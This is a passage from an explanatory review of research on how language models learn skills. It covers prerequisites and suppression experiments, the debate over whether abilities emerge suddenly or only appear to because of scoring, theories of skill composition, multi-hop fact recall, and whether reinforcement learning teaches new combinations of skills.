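In Alpaca, nearly every group helped with nearly every other, much as random groups would. In the legal texts, almost no group helped with any other. Only the third grouping had a structure in between. So a sensible-looking division of a subject into topics may be no guide to what a model should learn first.

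Where training on one skill did help a model learn another, the gains could be useful. One model was trained on equal parts of four Natural Instructions tasks: writing questions in Spanish, writing questions in English, and answering questions in each language. After the same number of training steps, its loss on writing Spanish questions was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained only on that task, although it had seen only a quarter as many examples of it. In an artificial puzzle about chains of reasoning, a model learned the third link in 35.9% fewer steps when two-thirds of its training was on the first two links.

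These are soft prerequisites at most. The models had already been pretrained and probably knew some of the component skills before the experiment began, so the results can't show that any of those skills was necessary.

Training a model to test every possible prerequisite link also takes a lot of compute, and some later work has used a method that needs less. *CurLL* (2025), a framework for testing how models learn in stages, used a language model to predict which skills are prerequisites for others. The paper acknowledges that some of the predictions were wrong, including a link from an English skill at one stage to a science skill at an earlier stage. A graph made this way may be a good source of guesses about which skills should come first, but only training can confirm them.

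### Suppressing a grammatical structure

Researchers can also test a suspected prerequisite by preventing a model from acquiring it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a fill-in-the-blank language model from 2018. BERT contains many small components called attention heads, which determine how strongly each word influences the model's processing of the others. During ordinary training, some heads come to each specialise in a particular grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object or an adjective and its noun.

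In BERT this structure appeared suddenly. Soon afterwards, the model's score began to climb steeply on a test of telling grammatical sentences from slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. The order was the same in every run. But across runs with different random starting weights, models with more of the structure were not better at grammar, which is a reason to doubt that the two are connected.

They therefore added a term to the training loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words, or rewarded it when they reversed the term's sign. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. A lower loss is better, and guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test.

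| Treatment of the structure | Loss | Grammar score | General language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar never happened. Angelica Chen and colleagues concluded that the structure is necessary for the model to develop grammatical abilities. This is much stronger evidence than the order alone, but "necessary" seems too strong. The suppressed model still scored 0.67, well above chance, and the researchers say that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. The penalty also worsened the loss and the general language score, so some of the damage to grammar may have come from interfering with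 attention in general.

The length of the suppression also mattered. Suppressing the structure briefly did no harm and even helped a little at first, though the benefit faded with longer training. If the suppression lasted too long, the structure never fully formed, even after the penalty ended. After about 6,000 steps, the models had found a different strategy, which seems to have made the usual one harder to learn. What a model learns first can therefore affect what it learns later, even when neither is a prerequisite for the other.

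### Suppressing copying

A later experiment of the same kind had the opposite result. Language models learn to copy quite suddenly. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in a text, the model predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mr". The ability to learn from examples in the prompt, called in-context learning, improves at about the same point in training. In 2022, researchers suggested that the mechanism for copying drives a wide range of in-context learning. The implicit curriculum study might seem to support them, since copying was among the first skills to emerge in every model.

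Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing the incentive to copy. They trained a model with a billion weights on ordinary text but left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying an earlier passage, about 32% of the total. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. They also checked that the drop did not come from training on fewer tokens. After 5,000 steps, a model that had skipped the same number of tokens at random repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the normally trained model, while the model without the incentive to copy reached 13.3%.

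They then gave the finished models 34 tasks in which copying shouldn't help, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The model with suppressed copying averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal one. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appeared among the examples by chance. When the researchers removed those examples, the model with suppressed copying scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal one, and the two models acquired the ability at about the same time.

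Copying and this broader kind of in-context learning therefore appear together in ordinary training, but the broader kind doesn't seem to need copying at full strength. Şahin and colleagues present the grammar experiment as a documented case of a prerequisite, and their own result as a case where a suspected prerequisite wasn't one. They did not eliminate copying entirely, so weak copying may still be necessary. The models were also poor at many of the tasks, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind, although two further runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

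### Teaching logic first

Researchers can also teach a model one skill at the start and see whether it learns later skills sooner or in a different order. Cheng and colleagues first trained a small model, with 254 million weights, on 2.6 billion tokens of formal logic. Each example gave some premises and a goal, and the model had to produce the next step of the proof. They then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. They trained three other models on the same web text. Two of these had first been trained on a similar amount of bracket languages or simple algorithms, and the third had no earlier training.

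After training on 2.6 billion tokens of logic, the logic model needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the unprepared model to reach an average of 80% on the 17 tasks. At the end of training, it averaged 87.4%, compared with 80.3% after brackets, 77.3% with no preparation and 76.8% after algorithms. These averages are fragile because one of the 17 tests has a single question, which can move the average by almost six points. But the logic model also led by at least 5.5 points on plurals and verb endings, where the tests have 344 questions in total. Logic made little difference to grammar. All four models levelled off early, at about 80%, on the test that Angelica Chen and colleagues used.

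Logic is thus a soft prerequisite for some of these skills, although the tasks don't obviously require it. A model doesn't need the rules of proof to turn "child" into "children", and the unprepared model learned many of the same skills from text alone.

The order in which skills emerged changed less than their timing. The correlation in emergence order between the unprepared model and the logic model was 0.80, about the same as the average between different models in the implicit curriculum study. Across all pairs of the four models, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. The order may depend largely on how common and how difficult each skill is in the web text, which all four models shared, while early training affects the speed. But each correlation covers only 10 to 15 tasks, and Cheng and colleagues trained only one model of each kind on the full text. Two unprepared models with different random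 starting weights might also correlate at only 0.80, in which case the logic training would have had no effect on the order.

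## Why do skills made of several parts appear suddenly?

A skill made of several parts tends to appear suddenly because one weak part is enough to spoil the result. A pupil who estimates and multiplies well but usually makes mistakes in subtraction will get most long divisions wrong, then start getting them right soon after the subtraction improves. Researchers have reported similar jumps in language models since 2022, but they disagree about how much of the suddenness comes from what the models learn and how much from how people score them.

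### Reports of abrupt new abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tests on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion.

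One of their cases shows that a smaller model's failure can mislead researchers. In the "Word in Context" test, a model must judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design but 540 billion weights, later beat chance.

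*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some writers use "emergence" more loosely, for any ability a model was not explicitly trained to have, whether or not it appeared suddenly. The dispute below is about sudden jumps.

### Can scoring create a jump?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets four of the five digits in a sum right scores zero, the same as a model that gets none right. If a task has *L* parts, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, then the chance of getting the whole task right is

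P(whole) = *pᴸ*

For a task with five parts, this gives:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

Improving each part from 50% to 60% raises the whole by about 5 percentage points, while improving each part from 80% to 90% raises it by about 26. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden. A model with a 3% chance of answering each question correctly will get all 20 questions on a test wrong more than half the time, and will then seem to lack the skill entirely.

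Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As the models got larger, the share of answers that were exactly right jumped, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts, even though the digits of a sum are not independent.

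Multiple-choice questions have only one part, but scoring can produce a jump there too. If the probability a model gives to the correct one of two answers rises from 40% to 49% and then to 51%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 0 to 1. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, had appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring.

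A smoother score shows progress better, but it isn't always the one that matters, because someone who asks a model for a sum needs every digit to be right.

### Where the dispute stands

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six of their tests, larger models had lower loss even while their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because the quality of the intermediate steps in multi-step problems also rose suddenly.

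Later work mostly supports that view. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a finding by Du and colleagues that models start to improve on certain tasks only when their pretraining loss falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when performance is scored continuously. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in the loss on single examples and in models' internal activity during training.

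Parity shows how a skill can appear suddenly even when the scoring gives partial credit, because a network that has found only some of the relevant positions does no better than chance. But parity networks make steady internal progress before the jump, so a sudden change in behaviour doesn't always reflect a sudden change inside the network.

It is still unclear which jumps in language models' performance reflect real internal changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different scoring method, set of questions or prompt, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it. The prompt matters because many of the original tests relied on examples included in the prompt. If larger models are just getting better at using such examples, one gradual improvement could look like many separate new abilities.

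### Waiting for the last part

In the table above, all five parts improve together. If instead four parts are at 95% and the fifth is at 10%, the whole skill succeeds only 8% of the time. Raising the fifth part to 95% takes the whole skill to 77%, even though the model has improved at only one part.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in small image generators. The models drew circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered only four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. To draw a small blue triangle, a model had to combine three changes it had only seen separately.

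The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but it kept drawing them in red, the more common colour. It began to use blue in new combinations around the 20th pass, and drew small blue triangles only around the 40th. Its score for them then rose abruptly.

Some of this abruptness comes from the scoring, because Okawa and colleagues multiplied three probabilities, one for each property. When they averaged the properties instead, progress looked smooth. But the correct colour did appear late, regardless of the scoring. An experiment with photographs of faces showed a similar order, with one exception. The researchers warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models.

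They also give a simple formula for how long a composite skill should take. Suppose a model has the same chance *q* of learning each of *n* parts at every step, and never forgets one. The chance that it has all of them after *t* steps is

(1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵗ*)*ⁿ*

If *q* is 1%, the model needs about 69 steps for an even chance of learning one part, 203 for all five parts of a five-part skill, and 495 for all hundred parts of a hundred-part skill. So adding parts delays the composite skill only a little. But the formula assumes that the model can learn every part from the beginning, and the networks trained only on the 16-bit parity could not.

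### Separate skills in order of usefulness

The formula covers one composite skill. A theory of language models also has to explain why their overall loss falls so smoothly if individual skills arrive suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge comes in separate units, such as a fact or a procedure, and that a model has either learned a unit or not. It learns the most useful units first. They assume that the *k*th most useful unit helps with a share of predictions proportional to

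*k*^−(α + 1)

where α is a positive number. After the model has learned *n* units, the avoidable part of its loss is then proportional to *n*^−α. With α = 0.4, halving the avoidable loss takes about 5.7 times as many units. Each unit contributes such a small drop that the total looks smooth.

The researchers tested the idea on a parity task with 500 separate subtasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned the subtasks one after another, roughly from the most common to the rarest. The loss on each subtask fell suddenly, while the average loss across all of them fell smoothly.

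The pattern is less clear in real language. In a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, the loss on some words dropped at one model size, but on most words it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many units. They acknowledge that learning might instead be gradual, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

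Their model also treats the units as independent, so the order of learning depends only on how often each one is useful. They note that a graph of dependencies might be more realistic. Ziming Liu and colleagues, who described the domino effect, kept the order by frequency but changed the timing. Suppose the tenth skill is 100 times rarer than the first. In the quantization model, it takes 100 times as long to learn. In the domino model, the network learns skills one after another, each in the same amount of time, so it finishes the tenth after ten times as long as the first. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity subtasks with the best-performing settings, the loss tended to fall at a rate between the two predictions.

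### Combinations from falling loss

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from the fact that understanding most text requires several skills at once. In one example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations. The theory assumes that each passage requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a long list. It also assumes that a model's avoidable loss closely tracks its mistakes on simple comprehension questions.

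Experiments on scaling suggest that training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text roughly halves the avoidable loss. Arora and Goyal derive a result about pairs of skills from this:

1. Suppose a model makes mistakes on some small share of passages.
2. Join the passages in pairs. A pair contains a mistake at most twice as often as a single passage does.
3. Scale up the model and its data tenfold, which halves the mistakes. Pairs now contain mistakes no more often than single passages used to.
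4. If each passage uses *k* random skills, a pair of passages uses 2*k*, which amounts to *k* random pairs of skills. Whatever the theory guaranteed for single skills before, it now guarantees for pairs.

A second tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and a third increase extends it to groups of eight. A list of 10,000 skills gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible groups of eight, far more than any training text could contain, so the model must be able to handle most combinations without having seen them.

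This theory predicts steady progress rather than a jump. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually as models grow. Their theory doesn't require any skill to come before another, and its guarantees apply only to most skills and only on text like the training text. It also makes the strong assumption that skills mix at random. Some skills rarely occur together in real text, and the theory gives little assurance that models can combine them.

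### Skills that unlock other skills

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) builds prerequisites into the theory. Its imagined model learns concepts from text and acquires skills from those concepts. The skills form levels, from basic to advanced. The model acquires an advanced skill only when it has learned at least one concept connected with that skill and has all of the skill's prerequisites on the level below.

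Two skills on the same level become linked if they occur together often enough in the training text and the model has the prerequisites of both. The model can then combine any two skills connected by a chain of links. For example, if skill A is linked to skill B, and B to C, the model can combine A with C.

A sudden change follows from a well-known result about random networks. While skills have fewer than one link each on average, they form only small, scattered groups. Above one link, a single giant cluster appears and grows quickly. If *c* is the average number of links and *g* is the share of skills in the giant cluster, then

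*g* = 1 − e^(−*cg*)

Solving this for a few values of *c* gives the second column below. The third column is *g*⁵, the chance that five randomly chosen skills are all in the cluster.

| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the giant cluster | Chance that five skills are all in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

Prerequisites delay the jump on higher levels. If two skills have three prerequisites each, and 90% of the skills on the level below belong to that level's cluster, the chance of a link between the two falls to 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what it would otherwise be. A task that needs skills from several levels can therefore improve, level off and improve again.

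Nayak and Varshney accept the argument about scoring, but maintain that the ability to combine skills still appears suddenly. They derive this from their assumptions and have not observed it in a trained model. They calculated their curves from values they chose, such as 100 levels with 1,000 skills each. Their theory correctly implies that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. But that result comes from the part about learning concepts from text, so it doesn't support the part about prerequisites.

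Percolation theory is the mathematical study of such sudden clustering. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) applies it to the training data instead of to skills. The paper derives a few common subtasks and many rare ones from the way data points cluster, much as the quantization model assumes. But it suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel. It addresses how common the subtasks are, but not which of them a model needs first.

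### A model with one component missing

The theories differ most in what they imply for a developer who manages to keep one component out of a model.

| Account | What happens if one component is missing |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative | The composite fails, unless the model can guess the missing part |
| Quantization | Predictions that use the component get worse, and the model learns everything else as usual |
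| Arora and Goyal | Combinations that include the component may fail, but most others are unaffected |
| Skill graph | The model never acquires the skills that require the component, or any skills that require those |

Some direct evidence supports the multiplicative prediction. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training pictures that showed a changed colour or shape, starting from none. With too few, the model could not make the change in new combinations. About ten pictures were enough for colour, but shape had a higher threshold.

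The quantization model's assumption of independence fails for the 16-bit parity, which networks learned only when their training included the atomic tasks. But the researchers designed the parity task to have dependent parts, so the result doesn't show how often the assumption fails in ordinary language.

Arora and Goyal's theory is hard to test in this way because it concerns averages. If each passage uses eight of 10,000 skills, any one skill appears in only about 0.08% of passages. A model that lacks that skill could fail all of them and still handle most combinations, as the theory predicts. The paper offers only an illustration, in which a chatbot wrote a few lines meant to show four skills at once.

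The skill graph gives the strongest prediction, that a model must learn every prerequisite of a skill before the skill itself. The order that Emmy Liu and colleagues measured in language models fits this only loosely, because some composite skills emerged before the models could pass separate tests of the components. The experiment on BERT is stronger evidence against this prediction, because the model kept much of its grammar even when the researchers suppressed a structure it normally uses for grammar.

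## If a model has all the parts, does it have the whole?

A model can do every part of a task and still fail at the whole. A pupil who estimates, multiplies and subtracts well may still be unable to do long division, because the pupil must also learn which step comes next. In language models, this gap depends largely on whether the model can write out its intermediate steps and how much practice it has had combining skills.

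### Several skills in a few sentences

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested how well chatbots combine skills they already have. The researchers listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor, and 100 topics, such as gardening. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry, so the models had presumably read about all of them. For each test, the researchers picked *k* skills and a topic at random, then asked the chatbot to write a text on that topic that showed all *k* skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences.

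For one question, the model had to write two sentences about sewing that used a metaphor, a red herring and *modus ponens*, the argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". It compared stitches to notes in a symphony and then changed the subject to birdsong. The grader, also a language model, gave it points for the metaphor and the red herring but none for *modus ponens*, because the text had an "if" and a "then" but never reached a conclusion. The test is hard for people too. The researchers spent more than seven minutes on average on each four-skill question they tried.

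The table shows how often three models got full marks on the strictest version, which left out common skills and gave no credit for a skill the text mentioned by name. Each model had three attempts at each question, and the best one counted.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
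| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 22% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

These scores are now history, because all three models are long out of date. But the researchers also used them to argue that GPT-4 was not just repeating combinations from its training text, and that argument is still of interest. They estimated that a typical skill on the list appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and a typical topic in at most 0.22%, in a collection of at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the share of five-skill combinations that appear anywhere in the collection is at most

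0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.07

GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the combinations of five skills, so at least five in twelve of its successes were new. With six skills the limit is 0.1%, so nearly all its successes must have been new. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills, and they used a public collection because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. The limit for six skills could be much too low and most of the successes would still be new, but the result for five skills has little room for error.

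### Practice at combining

Smaller models can learn from examples how to combine skills. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, had GPT-4 write roughly 14,000 short texts, each showing one, two or three skills, and fine-tuned two small models on them. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48 skills, from areas such as logic and common sense, appeared only one at a time. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of those 48 skills. The table gives the results for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights.

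| Fine-tuning texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

The model therefore got better at combining skills it had never seen combined during fine-tuning, and at combining more of them at once than any of its examples did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it had learned a "meta-skill" of combination. Some of the gain may reflect a narrower skill, since the examples also taught the model how to fit several devices into a few sentences. The scores for four and five skills also stayed low. But the trend was similar when Claude 3 Opus did the grading, so the gain wasn't just due to GPT-4 favouring texts in its own style.

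Practice on single skills was a poor substitute. It raised the Llama model's score on single literary and rhetorical skills from 52% to 87%. If combining skills were no harder than using each one separately, the model should have succeeded on more than half of the pairs. It succeeded on 15%, about the same as the 17% before practice. The other model, Mistral 7B, improved more on pairs, from 18% to 43%, so the size of the gap varies between models.

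Mathematics shows the same gap. Huang and colleagues' arithmetic drill, which hardly helped Llama 2 with word problems, also did little for Mistral, raising its accuracy on the hard problems from 20% to 22%. Further training on worked solutions that used the drilled arithmetic raised it to 37%. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

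The way a model learns individual skills can make it better at combining them. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) taught models single skills through written reasoning in a format designed to be joined to other reasoning. These models then combined the skills better than models taught in other ways, even though they had seen no examples of the skills combined.

### Two facts and one question

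The simplest combination joins two facts. To say when Zinedine's closest friend was born, a model has to recall that the friend is Thierry and then recall Thierry's birth date. If the model can write out its reasoning, it can write "Thierry" first and then answer a question about him, but if it has to answer at once, it must recall the name and use it without writing it down.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models were usually right when they could write out the steps. Without writing out the steps, they failed to combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one learned in pretraining.

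Invented facts are useful here because a model can answer a question about real facts correctly without connecting them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" only because it has often seen that name near hers, so they left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

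Real facts may be easier for models to combine because they appear in many contexts in the training text, including alongside related facts. Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026) tested the importance of such contexts in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by controlling all of the pretraining text. They invented 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. The pretraining text included separate facts about everyone, but it combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only some of the people. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on two-step questions about three-quarters of that group. They tested it on the remaining quarter and on the people who had never appeared in a combined text, requiring it to answer at once.

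| Combined texts in pretraining | Two-step accuracy, people from the first group | Two-step accuracy, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% |
| Friend or enemy named | 8% | 1% |
| Friend or enemy not named | 62% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured data | 83% | 1% |

In the first row, the model answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly for both groups, so it knew the parts. Naming the friend in the combined texts didn't help on its own, perhaps because the model could learn two ordinary facts side by side without having to join them. Even when the model became good at two-step questions about the first group, none of that ability carried over to anyone else. Karmim and colleagues suggest that it learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of joining facts.

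They call combined texts a "strict prerequisite" for this kind of reasoning, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Their models had at most 774 million weights, they ran each experiment once, and they tried only one mixture of separate and combined texts. Much larger models trained on ordinary text do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports results on questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died?" (He was 86, so the answer is radon.) Without writing out any reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

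A three-step question requires joining facts twice instead of once. If each join succeeded independently 60% of the time, Gemini would score 36%, close to its actual 34%. The same calculation gives 10% for Opus 4, which scored 7%. So these models seem to have some general but unreliable ability to join facts silently.

### Does training by reward teach new combinations?

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Developers use it to train models that reason at length, especially in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models new skills or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

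Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds therefore reveals skills that a model has but rarely uses.

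With one attempt per problem, models trained by reward beat the base models they started from, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every test. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version after 128 attempts. To check whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They conclude that current reward training makes good solutions more frequent but adds no new ones and loses some. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve. Zhao and colleagues used this method when they trained small models on GPT-4's texts.

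### The f(g(x)) experiments

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, objected that most such tests use problems that the base model can already solve, so training on them is unlikely to teach it anything new. To control what the model had learned, they designed a task using 25 functions that change a string of letters, with meaningless names such as "func_16". One function deletes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then into "saehit".

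The training had two stages:

1. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights learned what each function does. The researchers collected its correct answers to questions that included the function's definition, then trained it on those answers with the definition removed.
2. The model practised on problems that gave only the names of the functions. Some versions practised on single functions and others on pairs, with one function applied to the result of another.

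The researchers tested the model on combinations of functions that it had not practised on in the second stage. They also compared two ways of training on pairs. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, which ran for several rounds, the model generated answers to the same problems, and the researchers trained it to predict the text of the correct ones.

| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
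|---|---|---|
| Reward training on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Next-token training on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reward training on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reward training on pairs also raised accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%, so the gain required both rewards and practice at combining. Next-token training can also teach combination, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. But their texts came from a stronger model, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model had only its own correct answers to learn from.

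The models' mistakes changed too. On problems with three functions, the models in the first two rows of the table usually ignored all but one function or misread how the functions fitted together. After reward training on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and 55% of its answers had the right structure but got an individual function wrong. The training seems to have taught it how to combine functions, leaving its knowledge of each function as the main weakness.

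The ability also carried over to another task. In Countdown, a model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, for example making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 − 14 + 18). Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both tasks, with only two numbers in Countdown, and then gave it reward training on the string functions alone. With three numbers, accuracy depended on what the model had practised:

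| Countdown basics | Reward training on strings | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | 35% |
| No | Single functions and pairs | Failed completely |

The last two rows suggest that the model learned something general about combining but could use it only where it knew the parts. The researchers call the parts prerequisites but don't claim that the parts are strictly necessary. They did not test whether a model could learn the parts and how to combine them at the same time, by reward alone.

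Yuan and colleagues also repeated the many-attempts test. On easy string problems, the base model caught up as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on hard ones it fell further behind. On problems with five functions, the trained model led by 4 percentage points on a single attempt and by about 25 after 1,024 attempts. Both groups can therefore be right. Reward training mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve with luck, but it can also add new combinations where the base model almost always fails, if training includes combinations.

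### Does a model need a first example?

Later experiments conflict on how much practice a model needs at combining skills before reward training can help. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers. They then rewarded it for solving chains of three to five problems, where each answer fed into the next. The model improved substantially if the fine-tuning had included some chains of two, but not at all if it had included only separate problems, even though it could solve each kind separately. The researchers say this result is "in tension" with the string experiments.

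The difficulty of the first training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for solving pairs of functions, which it could sometimes do from the beginning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more, and a model that never completes a chain never earns a reward. This explanation fits the earlier theoretical result that reward training needs some initial chance of solving a short piece of the problem.

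Two other controlled studies also reached different conclusions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so the researchers knew everything the model had seen. After reward training, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, taught models to write programs from 119 basic operations. They found that fine-tuning established the ability to combine operations, and that reward training maintained this ability without extending it to longer combinations. A handful of fine-tuning examples that allowed no shortcut was enough to establish the ability, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect.

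On more ordinary mathematics, the evidence suggests that practice at combining helps. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one fed into the next. A model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of three-problem chains after reward training on pairs, compared with 40% after reward training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. But these models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so the gains don't show that reward training can teach combination from scratch.

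The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) followed a model as it learned the arithmetic game Countdown through reinforcement learning. The model mastered solutions that split the work evenly between two smaller calculations before long one-sided chains, and some one-sided structures remained unreliable. A model that can combine three skills in one arrangement may therefore fail to combine the same three in another.

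### What follows from having the parts

A model can have all the parts of a skill and still lack the skill, so failure doesn't show that a part is missing. For example, Karmim and colleagues' model had learned both of the facts needed for questions that it almost always got wrong. Success doesn't show that a model used the parts either, because it may have taken a shortcut.

A model that has the parts may need little more to gain the whole. To combine two facts it knows, a model often only needs to be allowed to write out the steps. For skills, a few thousand examples of combining them made a large difference, even when the examples involved other skills. It is less certain how far this applies to today's largest models, because most of the controlled experiments used small models and artificial tasks. Large models have also had much more practice at combining things, which probably narrows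 the gap between having the parts and having the whole.

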